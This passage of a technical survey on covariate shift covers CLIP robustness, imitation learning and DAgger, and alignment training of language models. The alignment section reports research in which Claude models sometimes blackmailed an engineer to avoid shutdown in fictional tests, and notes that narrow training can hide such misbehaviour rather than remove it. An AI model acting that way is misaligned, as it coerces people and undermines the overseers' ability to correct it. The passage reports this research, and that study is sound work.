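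CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so Fang and colleagues tested the possible causes one by one. To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained the same type of network on them twice, once with the captions and once with the category labels. Both versions fell on roughly the same line when accuracy on shifted data was plotted against accuracy on ImageNet, so captions alone did not make the model more robust. However, the caption model was only about 30% accurate, so this comparison is weak evidence about highly accurate models.

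Their next experiment used about 15 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, a collection on which CLIP training does give effective robustness. They took a network trained on these images without any text and taught it the categories using the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one category. The network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on shifted test sets, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on the same collection. Its effective robustness was also similar.

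Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's advantage comes mainly from its more diverse training data. Changing the wording of the phrases did not explain the advantage, and similar training methods used by other researchers on ImageNet alone did not reproduce it. Earlier work had shown that training set size does not affect effective robustness if the kind of data stays the same. Captions help indirectly, because they make it possible to use images that nobody has sorted into categories.

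This rules out several explanations but does not settle the central one. A model trained on diverse data may learn to recognise objects in a more general way, or its training data may simply contain images like those in the tests.

### Removing the supposedly new inputs

Two research teams with many members in common have tested this directly and reached conclusions that at first seem to conflict. Both trained CLIP models from scratch on data from LAION, a public collection of web images and captions.

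Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, measured how much CLIP's accuracy depends on having similar images in its training set, LAION. On a test set of black-and-white sketches, CLIP recognised about 35% of those with no similar image in LAION and up to 69% of those with a duplicate there. They then removed every training image that was more similar to a test image than any ImageNet training image was, and retrained CLIP. Accuracy on the test sets fell only slightly, so near-copies of the test images cannot explain most of CLIP's success.

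But removing near-copies of test images can leave other images of the same kind in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the 187 million images left after this pruning were renditions, meaning drawings, paintings and other images with simplified textures. A model can learn to recognize objects in sketches from other sketches, even if none closely matches a test image.

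The 2024 study therefore removed renditions as a class. The team labeled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers on the labels, and used the classifiers to extract 57 million images that were almost certainly photographs. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets and compared four CLIP models of the same size, each trained on 57 million images. The accuracies below are averages over five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions.

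| Training images | Share of renditions | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | Close to 0% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | About 8–14% | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 23% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 28% | 38.6% | 42.1% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the same model trained with them, but no less accurate on photographs. This is the cleanest evidence on the two explanations, because only the kinds of training image differed, not the model or the number of images. The shift is also close to a pure covariate shift, since people call a drawing of a dog a dog, just as they do a photograph of one. The true effect may be slightly larger, because the classifier used to select photographs was about 98%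 precise, so up to about a million of the 57 million images may not have been photographs.

The random sample shows how little overlap can be enough. With 8% renditions, it contained about 4.5 million of them. If the deployment inputs were renditions of the same kinds, no importance weight would exceed about 13. Raising the share to 28% added only 2.5 points of accuracy. (The random sample also had many images that were hard to classify as either kind, and some of these probably helped.)

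Training on photographs helped models recognise renditions. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above guessing with so many categories, and models that had seen more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. But adding a few renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

Training on more photographs did not close the gap either. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with datasets of 4 million to 57 million images. At every size, the model trained only on photographs had about 40% of the other model's accuracy on most rendition test sets. They expect the same for larger datasets. This is an extrapolation, since commercial models train on far more data, but it is plausible because the photograph-only model's relative accuracy showed no sign of improving over a fourteenfold increase in dataset size.

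### A controlled benchmark from 2026

Web images differ in many ways at once, so some researchers create shifts artificially. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, trained three types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on altered versions of its test images, for example with added noise. The training images, categories and task stayed the same. They asked whether any quantity calculated without the altered images could predict which networks would perform best on them.

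They call these changes covariate shifts but do not test whether p(y|x) stays fixed, and strictly speaking it may not. Suppose that a clean input is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and that the label is "cat" for 0 and 1 and "dog" for 2 and 3. Random noise then raises a quarter of the inputs by 1 and lowers another quarter by 1. An input of 2 always means "dog" in the clean data, but a quarter of the 2s in the noisy data are cats that moved up from 1. Some information about the label has been lost, as in the earlier example of an instrument's reading. The change in p(y|x) matters little if people can still recognise the altered image.

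The main comparison covered only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, which can misclassify at most about 1.4% of their training images. Nakai and colleagues scored each method for choosing a network by the gap between the chosen network's accuracy on training images and its accuracy on altered ones. A score of 0 means that the method always chose the network with the smallest gap, and 1 means that it always chose the one with the largest.

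| Method of choosing a network | Average score |
|---|---|
| Low sharpness, scaled by the size of the parameters | 0.13 |
| Low sensitivity to small changes in the input | 0.14 |
| High accuracy on unaltered images set aside from training | 0.18 |
| Random choice | 0.39 |
| Low loss on unaltered images set aside from training | 0.44 |

Sharpness measures how much the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. The differences among the top three methods are within the margin of error. Accuracy on familiar images was a useful guide here, but loss on the same images was no better than chance. No measure was reliable throughout, and in one detailed comparison, many ranked networks about as badly as chance when only the learning rate (the size of the training steps) differed.

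These results are a reason not to choose a model by whichever familiar score is convenient, which is consistent with Sugiyama and colleagues' argument about model choice. They do not show how large pretrained models behave, because all three types of network were small and trained only on CIFAR-10.

*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) describes an experimental design that starts from a pretrained network and alters the training data. It separately varies how often three classes appear and how much noise the images contain, then tests every model on the same 2,000 unaltered images. This distinguishes the effect of label shift from the effect of a change in the inputs.

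### Alignment training as a covariate shift

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train a model to behave well. The input x is everything the model receives, including its instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools it may use, and the output y is the desired response. The developer decides which responses are acceptable, and a good response to a given input in training is still good in deployment. The developer's choice therefore keeps the relation between x and y fixed, so no argument about causes is needed. Covariate shift occurs when users put the model in situations that training did not include.

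This description has limits. A developer may not have decided what the model should do in a situation nobody foresaw, and then there is no fixed relation to learn. The training examples may also fail to express the developer's decisions. People or other models write and score the examples, and a flexible model will learn any systematic mistakes they make.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, reports a failure that fits this description. The researchers put Claude 4 models in fictional dilemmas where a model could advance its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, and the models sometimes did. Most of their safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, but in the tests they acted on their own with tools. The researchers think that the safety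 training did not cover such situations, and that the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs in stories behave.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less often in a scenario where the AI was called Claude than in the same scenario with another, randomly chosen name. The desired behaviour presumably does not depend on the name, so changing the name is about as clean a covariate shift as one can construct for a language model.

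### Which alignment training carried over

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on dilemmas like those in the tests. They then compared this with training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of extra training, averaged over three tests. Sizes are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

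| Extra training | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with responses that also reason about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | 1% or less |

Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour in situations very similar to the tests had surprisingly little effect. Adding the reasons for that behaviour made a much larger difference. Training on the advice conversations achieved the same result as the largest set of test-like dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The inputs in these conversations were much less like the tests, since the model used no tools and the person facing the dilemma was the user.

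The most important difference between the two methods appeared in a broader automated assessment that the researchers had kept separate. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour there, while the model trained on advice did best on the assessment's overall measure of misbehaviour. A developer who looked only at the original tests would have thought the two methods equally good. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like dilemmas risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

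Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training included dilemmas like those in the tests, and it almost never resorted to blackmail when tested. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include such dilemmas. This is weaker evidence because the two models also differ in other ways.

These results suggest that a model's performance depends on more than how closely its training inputs resemble the deployment inputs. The content of the training responses mattered at least as much as the kind of input, whereas with CLIP, including the right kind of image mattered most. After training on advice whose responses Claude had not rewritten to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate was still 19%. The results differ from CLIP's probably because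 pretraining had already given the model the knowledge it needed to behave well, so further training only had to determine which of its possible behaviours it would show. A CLIP model that has seen only photographs has no such knowledge of drawings.

Variety in the inputs still helped. In another experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to training conversations with harmful requests. The requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful. Even so, the model improved somewhat faster on the tests, which did require tool use.

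The same study offers limited evidence about reward models, which score responses so that a language model can learn from the scores. The researchers used Anthropic's reward model to select good responses to test-like dilemmas, but this worked even less well than the selection that reduced misbehaviour to 15%. They believe that the reward model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging what is appropriate in this setting, though they did not measure its accuracy directly. If they are right, covariate shift can affect both models, because the reward model makes errors on unfamiliar inputs and the language model then learns from those errors.

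### Whether documents about good behaviour carry over

Another approach is to train a model on documents about how it should behave before training it on conversations. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%, although the documents were not about blackmail. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning.

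In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show more directly why this can work. They trained models on documents about different specifications of good behaviour, then trained them all on the same examples. The models adopted different values in new situations. The earlier documents evidently determined what the examples left open, just as the starting point determined the prediction in the three-parameter model of the previous section.

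OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, had less encouraging results. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

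The documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions close to their content, and a smaller effect on questions from a textbook. In more realistic conversations, the versions trained on good and bad examples usually behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the version trained without the documents. On a test of concern for human well-being, the version trained on bad examples did better. On agentic tasks, the three versions did not differ significantly on average.

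The two companies' results partly agree, since OpenAI also found that documents about good behaviour helped in a blackmail scenario. Anthropic's reinforcement learning in this experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, which pushed the model in the same direction as the documents, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical problems. Anthropic's finding that the benefit persists may therefore not extend to long training on other tasks. The amount of text is less likely to explain the difference in results, since OpenAI used 340 million tokens and Kutasov and colleagues saw a clear effect from 14 million tokens of stories. The content of the documents may matter more, because OpenAI's described particular choices by fictional AIs, while many of Anthropic's explained the character and principles that Claude should have.

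Such success does not seem to be typical. Seven months after the experiments with advice and documents, the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models judged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey writes that the team set its new priorities partly because it needs to anticipate how training will affect a model's behaviour. For the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*, researchers could learn the effect only by training a model with each method and testing it in situations they had kept out of the training data.

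## Systems whose own actions change their inputs

The actions of a robot or a software agent help determine what it observes next. In most of the cases so far, the model had no such influence on its inputs. A classifier's answer about one photograph, for example, does not affect which photograph comes next. If a robot or agent learns by copying an expert, it trains on the situations the expert got into but is deployed in the situations it gets into itself.

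*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. A driver who is braking usually keeps braking, so in the recordings the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly, and the car learns to rely on it. If the car brakes once by mistake, that mistake becomes an input at the next step, and the car keeps braking. The car's own actions have changed its inputs, but the right response to each situation is the same, so this is a covariate shift.

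### How small errors compound

Plain copying, which researchers call behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning. The input x is the current state, the output y is the expert's action, and unweighted fitting produces a policy. Suppose the policy disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the states the expert visits, averaged over a task of T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost can grow with the square of T. For an expert that always does the same thing in the same state, the bound follows in three steps:

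1. Imagine that the learner and the expert start in the same state and have the same luck. They stay together until they first choose different actions. Up to that point the learner is in states the expert visits, so the probability that they part at step t is at most the learner's error rate at that step.
2. Once they part, the learner may be in states for which it has no training examples. In the worst case it pays 1 more than the expert at every remaining step, or at most T in total.
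3. The error rates of the T steps add up to εT, so the expected extra cost is at most εT × T = εT².

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, the highest possible loss. If errors did not affect later inputs, the learner would make one error on average, for a loss of 1.

The bound can be exact. A policy that always errs at the first step and never at the other 99 has an average error rate of 1%, but if that first error takes it over a cliff, it loses all 100 steps. If the risk of going over the cliff is instead 1% at every step, the expected number of lost steps is about 37. The quadratic growth is clearest in short tasks, where doubling the length from 10 steps to 20 raises the expected number of lost steps from 0.53 to 1.97.

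Errors can compound when each prediction becomes an input to the next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a model predicts a sequence this way, and one error makes all later predictions wrong until a second error cancels it. With a 1% error rate on correct inputs, the paper's formula gives about 29 errors in 100 steps.

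### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

The harm an error does depends on whether the expert could recover from it. Suppose that one wrong action raises the total cost by at most u if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let ε now be the learner's error rate on the states it visits itself. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost over T steps is then at most uTε. The bound follows from starting with the expert in control throughout and handing over one more step at a time to the learner. Each handover adds at most u times the probability of an error at that step.

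On a wide road, an expert can quickly correct a steering mistake, so u is small. If u is 2, the bound for ε = 0.01 and T = 100 is 2 instead of 100. At the edge of a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the new bound is no better than the old one.

This result requires a low error rate on the learner's own states, which the expert's demonstrations may not include. The paper's algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the missing labels:

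1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let that policy act, and ask the expert what it would have done in each state the policy reached.
3. Add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
4. Repeat, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can also take some of the actions in early rounds, so that less of the data comes from mistakes that later policies will never make.

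DAgger requires an expert who is available during training and can judge situations the expert would never have got into. Spencer and colleagues point out that this is hard for people, who have to give split-second commands without feeling their effect. The half-trained policy must also be free to make mistakes, which is safe in a video game but not on a motorway. The theorem requires roughly uT rounds and a training method whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy. DAgger improves the coverage of the training data, but it does not help if the model family is too small to contain a policy that does well on all the states collected.

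Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. Extra laps by a human driver did not improve plain copying, because the laps were nearly identical and did not show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the copying policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from further away, so its demonstrations never showed how to get out of that position.

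The gain was smaller in a third test, where a model read handwritten words letter by letter and used its previous answer as an input. Training with correct previous letters gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. Only a small part of the input depended on the model's own output. All three tests used linear models, so it is unclear whether a more flexible policy would have needed the extra labels.

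### Whether the model family contains the expert's policy

Spencer and colleagues take up that question by assuming unlimited demonstrations, so that any remaining error comes from the limits of the model family or of training. They distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Does the family contain the expert's policy? | Does the expert visit every state the learner reaches? | Bound on the extra cost of plain copying |
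|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Yes, once the learner has no error | 0 |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, at least occasionally | CuTε or εT², whichever is smaller |
| Hard | No | No | εT² |

In the easy regime, the learner copies the expert perfectly, so it visits only states that the expert visits and the shift disappears. Under ordinary covariate shift, even a model that fits the training data perfectly may face inputs from a different distribution. Spencer and colleagues therefore recommend collecting as much data as possible and using a broad model family, which is the standard advice of those who favour flexible models.

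In the Goldilocks regime, C is the largest importance weight, which is the highest ratio, over all states, of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does. With C = 5, u = 1, ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 5. Weighting the demonstrations by these ratios can remove the factor C from the bound. But the weights depend on which states the policy visits, which in turn depends on the weights used to train it. One solution is to train a separate policy for each step in turn, running the earlier policies in a simulator to find which states they reach. Another is to alternate between estimating the weights and retraining a single policy. Both need an accurate simulator but no more of the expert's time.

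In the hard regime, weighting the expert's data cannot help with states the expert never visited, and only further access to the expert avoids the T² factor.

Spencer and colleagues also tested plain copying on seven standard control tasks, with 25 demonstrations of each. It scored close to the expert on nearly all of them, including a simulated walking robot, where it scored 5,349 against the expert's 5,496. They conclude that the usual benchmarks belong to the easy regime, which left their weighting method almost no room to show an improvement. They conjecture that many real tasks belong to the middle regime.

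### When plain copying is as good as any other method

Real demonstrations are finite, so some error remains even if the family contains the expert's policy. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this error need not compound. They assume a deterministic expert, a family of N policies that includes the expert's, training with the log-loss, and a total reward between 0 and R. With n demonstrations, the learner's expected reward then falls short of the expert's by at most

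8R × log(2N/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps does not appear. For a million policies and δ = 5%, about 14,000 demonstrations keep the shortfall below 1% of R, whether the task has 50 steps or 500. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, which researchers had thought only methods like DAgger could achieve.

The proof is based on whole runs instead of single steps. Let ρ be the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once during a run. The two take the same actions until they first disagree, so ρ is the same whichever of them is in control. The shortfall is therefore at most Rρ, and ρ shrinks in proportion to log(N)/n because each demonstration is an example of a whole run.

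This is consistent with the classical bound, which starts from a given error rate per step. If a learner has an independent 1% chance of an error at each of 100 steps, 63% of its runs contain an error. If only 1% of its runs contain an error, its extra cost averages at most 1 per run. Foster and colleagues show how many demonstrations are enough to keep the share of runs with an error low.

Their assumptions matter a great deal:

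- The policy must share its parameters across steps, as a neural network that handles every step does. If each step has its own parameters, log N grows with T and the factor T² comes back. DAgger can then do better.
- If the expert acts partly at random, the shortfall shrinks only like 1/√n, and some tasks need a number of demonstrations proportional to T².
- If the family does not contain the expert's policy and its best member errs at a rate of ε per step, a term proportional to RTε can remain however many demonstrations there are. With R = T this is εT² again, as in the hard regime.

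Under their assumptions, Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can do better in the worst case than a shortfall proportional to T/n, where n is the number of whole runs, even with expert labels on the learner's own states. *A Note on Sample Complexity of Interactive Imitation Learning with Log Loss* (Li and Zhang, 2024) shows that when the expert labels single states instead, a version of DAgger that asks for one label per round can outperform plain copying. So asking the expert can still save labels, even in the setting most favourable to copying.

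In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall hardly changed as the task grew from 50 steps to 500. The learner had the same network architecture as the expert, so its family of policies contained the expert's policy by design. In a third task, where a language model had to close brackets in the right order, the shortfall grew with length. Longer sequences needed a more complex expert policy, and so in effect a larger family.

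### Why continuous actions are harder

The argument about whole runs requires the learner to match the expert exactly. This is possible if the actions are words or button presses, but not if they are real numbers such as steering angles. A learner may come within a thousandth of a degree of the expert's angle every time and never match it exactly, in which case ρ = 1 and the bound Rρ is useless.

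*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that tiny errors can grow exponentially when a system's actions change its inputs. In one of its simpler examples, the same rule updates a position x at every step, either to 1.1x + u or to −1.1x + u, where u is the action and the factor 1.1 is chosen here for illustration. The expert knows which rule applies and keeps x at exactly 0, so the demonstrations look the same under both rules.

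Suppose a small earlier error leaves the learner at x = 0.001. Any smooth policy with u = 0 at x = 0 is close to u = kx near x = 0, so each step multiplies x by 1.1 + k or by −1.1 + k. For any k, at least one of these factors has absolute value 1.1 or more. Under one of the two rules, the error therefore grows to at least about 0.12 after 50 steps and, if nothing limits it, to about 14 after 100.

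Their main theorem is more surprising because it concerns stable systems, in which disturbances die out if the learner does nothing. But the learner has to act, because it must copy the expert in the states the demonstrations show. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two stable systems that fit the same demonstrations, and any smooth policy that copies the expert well destabilises at least one of them. Up to a constant factor and an upper limit, the error in deployment is at least 1.05^T times the smallest error achievable on the expert's states. For T = 100, that factor is about 130. If the system is unstable when the learner does nothing, the factor can be 2^T, and no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid it.

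Errors compound in these examples even though the model family contains the expert's policy. A well-specified family is not enough to prevent this because any finite sample leaves some error for the system to magnify. If the error on the expert's states shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, making a task 100 steps longer can require about 130 times as many demonstrations for the same accuracy.

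The theorem for stable systems assumes that the learner does not know how the system responds to actions, that its policy is smooth and depends only on the current state, and that any randomness in the policy is the same in every state. Dropping one of the restrictions on the policy can break the construction. In a simulation of the hard case, ordinary copying got worse in deployment even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Policies that committed to four or eight actions at a time did much better, probably because the system had time to settle before the policy reacted again.

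Better data can also solve the problem. Plain copying multiplies the training error by a factor that grows only in proportion to T if the expert's policy corrects disturbances and its runs are spread smoothly over a region of states, for instance because someone adds noise to the expert's actions. The spread gives the learner examples of small deviations and how to correct them, a kind of overlap that perfect demonstrations lack.

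The two papers are consistent because their assumptions differ. Foster and colleagues assume that a model can learn to match the expert exactly, and Simchowitz and colleagues show that it cannot when actions are continuous. The walking robot's errors did not grow with the length of the task, even though its actions are continuous. This is compatible with the exponential bound, which concerns the worst systems, because the robot is probably not one of them.

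### Agents built on language models

A language model working as an agent reads its own earlier messages and commands, and their results, at every turn. It meets several of the conditions for plain copying to work, since it chooses from a finite set of tokens, uses the same parameters at every step and is usually trained with the log-loss. But developers often train a small model to copy a larger one, and the small model may be unable to represent the larger one's policy. The larger model also usually chooses its tokens partly at random. The theory does not establish which of these facts matters more.

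A model seems to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier ones, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls "self-conditioning". Asking models to check their own work did not fully fix this. Models stayed accurate for longer when shown only their most recent turns, but this works only if the task does not depend on earlier turns.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, studied agents that fix software bugs. They found that a student model's runs drifted further from an expert model's as a task went on. To correct for this, they let the student start each task and switched to the expert at a random turn among the first 30. They then trained the student only on the expert's part of the runs whose final code passed the tests. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing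 to find the bug before the expert took over and fixed it.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, a 7-billion-parameter student trained this way solved 14% more problems than one trained on complete expert runs, and a 32-billion-parameter student solved 13% more. The larger student solved 40.0% of the problems. The same researchers measured 36.4% for an earlier model trained on about as many expert runs, but its developers had reported 40.2%, so differences in testing can be as large as the gain.

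*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, either the student or the teacher is chosen at random to act, and the teacher is chosen less often as training proceeds. The teacher labels every turn with the action it would have taken, including turns where the student acts, and the student trains on these labels. The students had 4 and 8 billion parameters, the teacher had 30 billion, and training used 2,338 tasks.

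The students solved 27.3% and 29.8% of SWE-bench Verified, which was 3.9 and 3.6 points more than the best alternative. The benchmark has 500 problems, so each score has a standard error of about two points, and neither gain is conclusive alone. The best alternative also trained the student on its own states, using the teacher's probabilities for each token, so the gain over it does not measure the effect of covariate shift. Both methods beat plain copying of the teacher's successful runs, which is better evidence of that effect. Reinforcement learning also trains the student on its own states, but it did worse than either method. Its only training signal is whether a whole run succeeded, and in this comparison it used only 293 of the tasks.

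Lauffer and colleagues found that training a student on its own actions in those states could make it significantly worse, even when they kept only runs that passed every test. A successful run can still include long stretches of the student rereading the same file, and training then reinforces this repetition. They therefore discarded any run that repeated an identical action three times in a row or issued 20 file-reading commands in a row.
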